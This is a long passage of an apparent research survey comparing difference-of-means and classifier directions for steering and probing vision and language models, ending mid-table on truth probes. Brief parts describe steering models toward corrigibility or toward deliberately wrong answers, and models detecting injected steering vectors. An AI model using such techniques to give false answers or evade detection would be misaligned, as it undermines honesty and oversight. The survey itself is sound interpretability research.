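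Turner and colleagues cite arithmetic on word vectors and the "smile" directions found in image generators as precedents. They also cite Alain and Bengio's linear probes, and take the term "steering vector" from an earlier paper by Subramani and colleagues. Turner and colleagues don't cite Net2Vec or TCAV, and neither do Subramani and colleagues, who build mostly on systems that compress a sentence into a vector and then rewrite it. For steering, Panickssery and colleagues cite only work on language models, including that of Zou and colleagues, so their connection to vision research is indirect.

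Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas co-wrote both the TCAV paper and the 2023 paper on inference-time intervention, which steers a model towards true answers. Turner and colleagues describe that method as similar to theirs but developed independently.

Judging by the citations, steering probably developed alongside TCAV from shared earlier work, rather than from TCAV itself. Citations are imperfect evidence, because authors can leave out an influence or cite a paper that didn't influence them. But word vectors and linear probes came before both methods, and steering also had a precedent in image generators. The formula is also simple enough that several groups could have found it independently.

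## Is the better direction a classifier's weights or a difference of means?

A difference of means is usually better for changing a network's activations, while a classifier's weights are usually better for detecting a concept in them. Steering, TCAV and shortcut correction all need a vector that points from one group of activations to another, and the direction that best separates the groups may not do that. Researchers reached much the same conclusion for image classifiers and language models, although a few results favour a classifier's weights.

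### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem for neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain recordings and then read a large weight as a sign that a brain region is involved. The paper calls the classifier's weight vector a filter because the vector extracts a signal from the recording. A pattern is the vector that describes how strongly that signal appears in each channel.

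Their simplest case has the same numbers as the earlier cat and happy example. One channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the heartbeat, and the pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in the first channel. A surgeon who mistook the filter for a map of the signal's location could cut into unrelated tissue.

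A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else. If it only had to amplify the signal, the pattern would be the best vector, but cancelling the rest requires different weights. A large weight can therefore mean that a unit carries the concept, or that it carries noise that the classifier subtracts.

Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for turning a filter into a pattern. For a single concept, the pattern points along Σw, where w is the filter and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, which lists how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together.

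### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units, and the difference of means for a concept is d = (2, 0), so the concept changes only the first unit. Within each group, both units have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier has weights along S⁻¹d, where S is the covariance matrix within each group. Here the weights point along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from d.

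The second unit contains no information about the concept, but it does reveal much of the noise in the first unit. The classifier subtracts that noise and separates the groups better:

| | Difference of means, (1, 0) | Classifier, (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' average readings | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1 | 0.6 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Where (0, 0) ends up when the first unit rises by 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1.6) |

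The last row shows the effect of steering. If the average negative example is at (0, 0), adding the difference of means moves it exactly onto the average positive example. Adding the classifier's vector also lowers the second unit by 1.6, although the concept never lowers that unit. The result is (2, −1.6), and only about 3% of positive examples are that unusual, given how the units normally vary together.

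The formula for patterns removes the tilt. With groups of equal size, the full dataset has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Multiplying this covariance matrix by (1, −0.8) gives (2 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.36, 0), which points along d again. LEACE uses the filter to measure a concept and the pattern to subtract it.

### Tests in image classifiers

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this distinction to CAVs. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activation. They instead predicted each unit's activation from the label and called the result a pattern-based CAV. For yes-or-no labels, it is the difference of means.

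To know a concept's true direction, they added the concept to images. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single part, such as the wings. The true direction for an image was the change in its activation when they added the concept.

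The difference of means had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the classifier's weights in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 on all three datasets. The classifier had the higher AUC, as in the worked example. Rescaling the units before training brought the classifier's vector closer to the true direction, but not as close as the difference of means.

This result is less surprising given the choice of ground truth. If adding a concept shifts activations by some average amount, a difference of means is a direct estimate of that amount. The effects on applications are more informative.

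Pahde and colleagues ran TCAV on the cartoon birds, where the network has to rely on the part that defines each species, so the TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier-based CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. In ResNet-18, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

This test covers only concepts that matter to the model, so a method that gave every concept an extreme score would also pass. A two-unit simulation tested a concept that the model ignored. The sensitivity along the difference of means was correctly zero, but the sensitivity along the classifier's vector changed with the direction of the noise.

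They also tried to stop networks from relying on the added shortcuts by retraining each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept vector. They then added the shortcut to every test image. The table shows accuracy on those images, and "best classifier" in the table means the best of four types.

| Network and shortcut | No correction | Best classifier | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
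| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

The difference of means did better in three of the four cases. But it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on images without the timestamp from 84% to 76%, compared with 83% for the best classifier, possibly because the vector included something useful for the diagnosis. For real band-aids in skin photographs, the choice of vector made little difference in these two networks, which hardly relied on band-aids in the first place.

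Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifiers for deciding whether an image contains a concept, for example in a concept bottleneck model.

### Inference-time intervention

The first prominent comparison in a language model came from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method acts on attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that bring in information from other text positions. It has three steps:

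1. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate.
2. Pick the heads with the most accurate probes. The researchers used 48 heads in LLaMA-7B.
3. At every new token, add a "truthful" vector to the output of each chosen head. Its length is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation along that direction.

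For the third step, they compared the probe's weights with the difference of means. Their main score multiplies how truthful the answers are by how informative they are, so a model can't score well by always answering "I have no comment". The last column measures how much each vector changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

| Vector added | Truthful × informative | Change in predictions |
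|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random direction | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The difference of means gained 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe's weights. Li and colleagues searched for the best strength for each vector separately, so a poor choice of strength probably doesn't explain the gap. The difference of means also disturbed ordinary predictions more. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes the model to produce truthful text.

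They still used the probes to choose the heads, which is sensible because that step only requires knowing where the information is readable.

The method worked better on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, where it raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. But it scored lower than prompting in a test on LLaMA-7B where each method could use only 5% of the questions. Intervention scored 43.5%, putting example answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, and doing both scored 51.4%.

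### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They first located the activations that affected the output by copying activations from a run with a true statement into a run with a false one. The activations at the end of the statement had a clear effect, as did those at the city's name and the final answer.

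They then computed truth vectors from several sets of statements and tested them on a different topic, the meanings of Spanish words. They prompted LLaMA-2 to label each statement TRUE or FALSE, and added each vector to the activations of false statements. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones.

| Source of the vector | 13B, classifier | 13B, difference of means | 70B, classifier | 70B, difference of means |
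|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, plus versions with "not" | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" statements | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Non-factual text with a likely or unlikely ending | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference of means had the larger effect in every row, although the probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements. When the researchers subtracted the vectors from true statements, the difference of means did better in all five comparisons on the 13B model but in only two of five on the 70B model.

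Part of the gap probably comes from the vectors' different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. Under this rule, a classifier's vector is shorter than the difference of means unless the two point the same way. In the worked example, the classifier's step would be (1.22, −0.98), which moves the first unit only 61% of the way. A larger angle between the two vectors would leave a larger shortfall. The results still show that a good probe score doesn't guarantee an effect on the output, but they don't separate the effect of direction from that of strength.

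Marks and Tegmark use probes to classify statements as true or false. For the kinds of statements a probe was trained on, they multiply the difference of means by the inverse covariance matrix, as the best classifier does in the worked example. For other kinds, they use the plain difference of means because the noise may be different. On those statements, the plain difference was about as accurate as other probes in the two larger models, but less accurate in the 7B model.

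### The worst-case argument

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI gives a mathematical argument for using the difference of means. Suppose the model reads a concept with some unknown linear rule β · a + c. We assume only that this rule predicts our labels better than a constant guess would. Then β must have a positive dot product with the difference of means. Otherwise, the rule's average output would be no higher for the positive examples than for the negative ones, and under the usual measures of prediction error it couldn't predict the labels better than a constant.

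Adding the difference of means therefore raises the reading of every such rule, and no other direction is guaranteed to do so. In the worked example, suppose the model's rule has β = (1, 2), which separates the groups with an AUC of about 0.69. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), raises the rule's reading by 1. Adding the classifier's weights, (1, −0.8), changes it by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so steering with the classifier would have the opposite of the intended effect.

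The argument is useful because researchers rarely know how a model reads a concept, and because it allows for labels that match the model's concept imperfectly. But it guarantees only the sign of the change, and the change could be tiny. It also assumes that the model's rule is linear. If the model reads the concept along (1, −0.8), the classifier's vector is the most efficient choice, and a step along it has 28% more effect than an equally long step along (1, 0).

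### Wider comparisons of steering vectors

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares the estimators on seven behaviours in a 7B Llama chat model, using the same layer throughout. It also proves that the difference of means is the fixed vector that minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative example and its positive partner. This follows because an average minimises squared error. The proof doesn't show that this vector is best for steering behaviour, because a small distance in activation space can still have a large effect on what the model does.

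On multiple-choice questions, the difference of means worked best for all seven behaviours. Adding the vectors gave the answer matching the behaviour an average probability of 71% with the difference of means, 56% with a classifier's weights and 53% with PCA on differences. Subtracting them gave averages of 23%, 33% and 42% respectively, where lower is better.

The results were more mixed for free-form answers. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers measured the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting each vector. The difference of means had the larger gap for four behaviours and the classifier for three. The classifier had the larger average gap (1.65 against 1.09), mostly because its gap for corrigibility was 7.58.

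When the model already favoured the matching answer, adding the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 points, while adding the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12. Im and Li point out that the difference of means is designed to move negative examples without accounting for positive ones, which it can push too far.

Differences in vector length also make these results harder to interpret. Im and Li found that the two vectors had similar directions for corrigibility, but the classifier's was much shorter. They multiplied each vector by at most 3 in the multiple-choice tests, which may have limited how much the classifier's vector could improve the answers. A shorter vector would also turn fewer right answers into wrong ones.

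Sometimes the two methods give nearly the same vector. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The paper suggests that a classifier may be preferable in such cases. Better separation is a good reason to use a classifier for detection, but it isn't evidence of better steering. A classifier's boundary can also indicate which tokens need steering.

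Researchers can also choose a direction between the two. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a family of directions that ranges from the best linear separator to the difference of means. Researchers usually build such a family by adding a constant λ to each unit's variance before inverting the covariance matrix. In the worked example, λ = 0 gives (1, −0.8), λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 9 gives (1, −0.08). A probe trained on fewer examples than units can point in a different direction from the calculated separator, so results for this family may not apply to trained probes.

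### What a difference of means can't correct

A difference of means averages away noise unrelated to the concept, but it keeps every feature that differs between the two groups, such as the happier tone of the cat texts in the earlier example. A classifier doesn't solve this. If the positive texts in the worked example are also longer, which raises the second unit by 1 on average, the difference of means becomes (2, 1) and the classifier's direction becomes (1, −0.5). Neither recovers the concept, and collecting more such texts doesn't help.

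Contrast pairs help because subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a network that generates particle physics data, points out that large effects in single pairs can also cancel in the mean. If one pair differs by (2, 10) and another by (2, −10), the difference of means is (2, 0), which describes neither pair.

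The truth experiments illustrate a problem with the concept set. True statements such as "Beijing is in China" tend to contain words that belong together, and so do false statements with "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that a vector made only from statements without "not" may partly represent this association, and that using both kinds of statement cancels it. For the 13B model, adding the "not" statements increased the effect of the difference of means from 0.77 to 0.85.

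The vector from non-factual text shows the risk of judging a vector's label by its effect. It was derived from likely and unlikely endings, and probes trained on that text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. The vector still had an effect of 0.70 on the 13B model. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements used for testing, so a vector for "probable text" could easily be mistaken for a vector for truth.

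Balancing the examples doesn't always help. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but reduced the effect of the difference of means on the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

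## How reliably do steering vectors produce the behaviour they are named for?

Most steering vectors shift a language model towards the named behaviour on average, but in the most thorough tests they had the opposite effect on about a third of inputs. Some behaviours respond well and others hardly at all. Prompting usually works better, and the conclusions depend heavily on how researchers measure success.

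### Effects on individual inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences in activations over many contrast pairs, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Their 40 datasets contain two-option questions about traits and behaviours, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

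For each question, they took the model's raw score (logit) for the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted its raw score for the other answer. They measured this logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. If the logit difference rises from −1 at strength −1 to 3 at strength 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means that the vector steers the model away from the behaviour it is named for.

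Earlier studies mostly reported averages, which can hide such failures. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 3 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on four. The average change is +1.4, although the vector fails on 40% of the questions. Tan and colleagues found a wide range of slopes for every behaviour, including negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

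Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked much better when the answer matching the behaviour was B than when it was A, and others showed the reverse. When the answers were Yes and No, vectors were generally better at steering towards Yes. In some datasets these two factors explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

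The training data can't have caused this in any simple way, because Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters. Balancing removes "A minus B" from the vector, but the model's response to the vector can still depend on the letter. For example, a vector might raise the logit difference by 3 when the matching answer is B and lower it by 1 when it is A, and adding more balanced examples wouldn't change that.

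### Changed prompts

People will use a steering vector with prompts that differ from the ones it was made from. Tan and colleagues tested how such differences affect steerability by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and comparing the results with and without them.

The vectors transferred fairly well. The rank correlation between the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so behaviours that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy to steer. The effects were weaker on average with the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

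Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the link was weak. This could be a problem for anyone who wants to use a vector to make a model do something it doesn't normally do.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each dataset combines a behaviour with a particular set of questions about it, so low steerability could mean either that the behaviour is hard to steer or that the questions are poor.

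### What predicts success

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training activations. They studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. About a third of the test inputs moved the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% between behaviours. Two measurements predicted both the size of the effect and the share of failures:

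- **Agreement** is the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference for each contrast pair. If the pairs all differ in roughly the same direction, their average represents them well.
- **Separation** is the gap between the two groups' average readings along the vector, divided by their standard deviation. A gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separation of 4, so the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, the separation is 1 and the AUC only about 0.76.

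*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, indicates how much the pairs disagree. Differences in conflicting directions cancel out, which makes their average shorter. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. Even for the most steerable behaviours, then, a typical pair's difference is far from parallel to the vector.

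More data doesn't fix unreliable steering. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs, so the extra pairs barely changed it, even where it steered badly.

Braun also trained classifiers on the activations, and they completely separated the two groups of training examples, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly and the steering vector fails to capture it, because each dataset had only 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

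### Seven ways to write the training prompts

A poor vector might come from poor prompts. Braun and colleagues therefore used seven kinds of prompt, each with a different combination of one or more of three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

None of the seven kinds of prompt produced clearly better steering vectors than the rest. The vectors from every kind had a positive average effect, but they moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. Yet the vectors were often very different, with cosine similarities between kinds of prompt ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

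The different vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. For individual inputs, however, the correlations between kinds of prompt were mixed, and some were negative, so two vectors for one behaviour can have similar average effects but fail on different questions.

In this experiment, prompts with instructions also produced differences that agreed more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. One likely reason is that the same instruction appeared in every pair, so part of the agreement came from its wording. Low agreement is a useful warning sign, but raising agreement doesn't necessarily improve the vector.

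Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for some behaviours. The results fit this conclusion, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from correlations in one fairly old model, and both studies used only multiple-choice questions.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used free-form text and many more concepts. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them answers that a language model had written to include the concept.

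The benchmark has two tasks, detection and steering. In detection, a method has to distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including some that use a related word in another sense. In steering, the model has to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model then gives the answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

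The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f). For example, grades of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any grade is zero, the final score is zero. The table shows averages over the four settings.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
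| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were the best at detecting concepts, with no significant difference between them. Prompting was far better than the other methods at steering. Difference of means scored 0.239 for steering, roughly the average if one answer in six scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. The linear probe steered even worse, although it detected concepts about as well, which is consistent with the earlier comparisons of the two vectors.

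ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector to detect the concept and to make the example answers more probable when it is added to the model's activations. On the smaller model it scored fairly close to prompting, but on the larger one prompting's score rose to about 1.07 while ReFT-r1's stayed at 0.63 or below.

AxBench is strong evidence that simple vectors are a poor way to make a model mention a topic. It is weaker evidence about traits such as honesty. Its concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoders (dictionaries of directions learned without concept labels), and Wu and colleagues note that these labels favour specific words over abstract ideas. Chat models also learn in training to follow instructions to mention a topic.

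### What later methods changed

Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting, mostly by training the vector instead of averaging activations. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduces RePS, an objective that trains the vector on preferences between answers. RePS beat earlier training objectives on four sizes of Gemma model and brought steering's performance considerably closer to that of prompting.

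*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains the intervention to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. The trained intervention scored higher than both prompting and LoRA in two of the four AxBench settings, one for each model. The gain came from answers that included the concept more fully, but on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

Plain contrastive vectors still tend to perform worse than trained or optimised ones. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes steering towards six levels of thinking from an educational scheme. For the level "understand", contrastive activation addition scored 0.752 on the AxBench scale, and the best method scored 0.950. Every method scored below 0.51 for the level "remember", which requires the model to stop elaborating.

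Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports scores of 0.867 for a trained "shift adapter" and 0.914 for LoRA over 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Wu and colleagues had reported about 0.64 for LoRA on that model. Tuning a baseline better can evidently change its score by more than the gap between many of the methods.

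### When a single vector is enough

Poor results may also come from a bad choice of layer and strength. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful single vector often exists but can take a lot of searching to find. They tested 20 concepts, including "hedging", "maritime" and "sycophantic", in three models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers built a vector for each concept at every layer, using five pairs of opposite instructions and 100 questions. A search program then tried 50 combinations of layer and strength. Some vectors worked over a broad range of settings and others only in a narrow one, so a study that uses the same layer for every concept will underestimate how well some vectors work.

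Agreement among the training differences helped locate the good layers. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement took an average of 8.2 trials to get within 5% of the best result, down from 13.7. However, it noticeably worsened the results for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

Some concepts remained difficult even after a thorough search. Robertson and colleagues explain this with a measure they call granularity, the average agreement between differences from the same question divided by the agreement among all differences. If differences agree at 0.6 within a question and 0.5 overall, the granularity is 1.2. A high value means the concept's direction changes from question to question, so one average vector has to be a compromise.

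Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best result found, so it accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation between concepts. After the search, steering matched or beat prompting for concepts with low granularity but stayed clearly below it for those with high granularity.

The comparison with prompting is biased towards steering, though, because Robertson and colleagues chose the best of many steering settings on the same questions they used to report the result, while the prompting figure was an average over five prompts. The study shows that tuning matters a lot, but not that it is the main problem for every concept, since results for the hardest concepts stopped improving even with more searching.

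### Costs to the rest of the answer

Strong steering can make text less relevant as well as less fluent. Wu and colleagues found that, for every method, answers followed their instructions less well as steering got stronger. In the earlier layers, even the concept became less evident when steering was too strong.

Steering vectors can fail to produce the intended behaviour in most trials. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) built vectors to make models give a particular wrong answer to factual questions. Averaged over six strengths, the vectors produced that answer in only 14% to 33% of trials, depending on the model. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent.

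The side effects of steering can be small at moderate strengths. Panickssery and colleagues saw little change on a test of general knowledge, and Braun and colleagues cite other work that found a modest loss on standard tasks. In *Steer Like the LLM*, combining a vector with a prompt improved instruction following but made some models' answers less coherent.

Prompting can also make answers less coherent. When Robertson and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to be apathetic, its answers averaged 46 out of 100 for coherence, and when they prompted it to be self-deprecating, the average was 48. The grader may have counted some of the trait itself as incoherence, since an apathetic answer is supposed to be unhelpful. The same error can make a steering vector seem to reduce coherence more than it does.

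Wu et al. and Robertson et al. chose the steering strength separately for each concept, so their results don't show how a vector would perform at one fixed setting. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) proposes a stricter test that keeps the setting fixed and checks together whether the vector controls the behaviour, preserves the model's other abilities and still works under stress.

### How the measure affects the verdict

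A multiple-choice test is precise, but its results are easy to misread. The third of inputs that move the wrong way includes every input whose logit difference fell, however slightly. If steering lowers the difference from 8 to 7.9, the model still gives the matching answer with near certainty. A rise from −4 to −2 counts as a success, although the model still prefers the other answer. The TCAV score has the same weakness, since it also ignores the size of each effect.

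Steering a model successfully on multiple-choice questions also doesn't guarantee success in free-form answers. In Im and Li's comparison, the difference of means clearly outperformed the other methods only on multiple-choice questions.

Free-form answers have to be graded, and the scores depend on the grader. Robertson and colleagues had three language models score the same 88,000 answers for how strongly they expressed the concept, and the average scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1 out of 100. The graders' scores were largely consistent about which settings worked better, with correlations of at least 0.82, so rankings are more trustworthy than absolute scores. But the same setting came out best under all three graders for only 9 of the 20 concepts.

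A vector's score also depends on how the grades are combined. Robertson and colleagues average the scores for concept and coherence, so a vector that does nothing can still get 50 out of 100 if the model's answers are perfectly coherent without any trace of the concept. AxBench gives those answers zero.

A minimum quality standard can also change the size of one method's advantage over another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares methods on 50 AxBench concepts, counting only results above a threshold for fluency and instruction following. A threshold of 1.0 out of 2 made little difference. Above 1.2, the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most, and above 1.6 no concept passed for every method. The methods ranked in the same order at every threshold that allowed a comparison.

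### Swapping concepts in vision-language models

Models that take in both images and text allow a more direct test, because a researcher can replace one visual concept with another in the activations and ask the model what it sees. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3 in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026).

To turn red into blue, they changed the activation h of every image token to

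h′ = h − (h · v_red) v_red + (h · v_red) v_blue

where both vectors have length 1. If v_red is (1, 0) and v_blue is (0, 1), the activation (3, 1) becomes (0, 4). A patch with no red in it, such as (0, 1), stays the same. The strength of the push therefore depends on how much red the model registers, and nobody has to choose it.

They made the colour vectors from drawings of simple shapes and tested them with 300 swaps on 60 real photographs. A swap succeeded if the model reported the new colour. In a harder test, they swapped combinations such as "red square" and "blue triangle" in drawings of several objects. The model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and still describe a third object correctly.

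The study compared three kinds of vector. The class average is the mean activation for a concept minus the overall mean. The probe vector comes from a classifier, and the constrained probe keeps only the main directions that the whole set of probe vectors shares.

| Test and vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, class average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour, probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
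| Colour, constrained probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Colour and shape, class average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Colour and shape, probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour and shape, constrained probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |

The class averages did very well on colours, and vectors from plain drawings worked even on photographs with varied shades and lighting. This is much better evidence for a visual concept vector than TCAV can provide, because the model reports a different colour after a large change. The harder test is more informative about side effects because it also requires the third object to stay the same. The best vector failed that test in more than half of the swaps in InternVL.

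The probes' poor results match the findings in language models, but some of the difference between probes and averages may come from the images rather than the method. For colours, the probes were trained on scenes with several objects, while the averages came from pictures of a single shape.

In ordinary use, the models also made more errors in finding an object such as a purple heart among other shapes when another object's vector was close to the target's. That could simply mean that similar objects are hard to tell apart. Better evidence comes from a second task, in which the models had to pick the colour most like a given one. Similarity between the vectors predicted the models' confidence better than distance on a colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 against 0.60 to 0.66.

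### The case for steering vectors

Steering vectors take few resources to use. They don't change the model's weights or take up space in the prompt, and 150 contrast pairs are usually enough to estimate one. Finding a good setting can take more. Robertson and colleagues ran a search of 50 trials with 100 questions each, which requires generating and grading 5,000 answers.

Steering vectors work well for some behaviours. For the six most steerable behaviours in Braun's thesis, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs, depending on the kind of prompt. That failure rate is too high for a safeguard that has to work every time, but may be acceptable for adjusting tone. Vectors may also resist some attacks better than prompts do. When used to suppress a concept, vectors trained with RePS withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated written instructions.

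Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend steering with sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*, and part of their argument applies to any vector. They point out that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They used human-tagged posts to select and label their directions, and steering with these directions came close to LoRA's scores but not to prompting's. They kept only the 50 best matches between directions and labels, so their concepts were probably easier than a random sample.

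More importantly, they argue that steering is a causal experiment. If a model talks about baseball after a researcher adds a "baseball" vector, we learn that this direction can affect what it writes, whereas a prompt asking for baseball would show that it can follow the instruction. The vector has to do more than a random vector of the same length, and its effect has to match the label, but it doesn't have to work better than a prompt. In safety tests, the model may also detect the injected vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained a model that then reported 95.5% of injections, while models without this training reported at most 8.1%.

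## Which problems with chosen examples returned in language models?

Of the eight problems that vision researchers found with user-chosen concepts, four returned in language models in much the same form, three returned in a different form and one hardly applies. The clearest evidence comes from attempts to find a vector for truth or honesty, because researchers have tested those vectors on many kinds of changed examples.

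### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B to tell true statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", from false ones. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic missing from the training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were only 37–41% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

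They concluded that the probes had learned a property that coincides with truth only in the training data. The property could be "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" or "easy to verify online", and a probe for any of these would have done well on the original tests.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that the activations contain two relevant directions instead of one. Their model of an activation is

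a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for a set of statements, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for statements with "not". The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity direction. The product τ·p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so t_P in effect tracks whether Paris is in France, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

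Suppose t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and μ is zero. A difference of means from ordinary statements points along (1, 2), and gives these readings:

| Statement | True? | Activation | Reading along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
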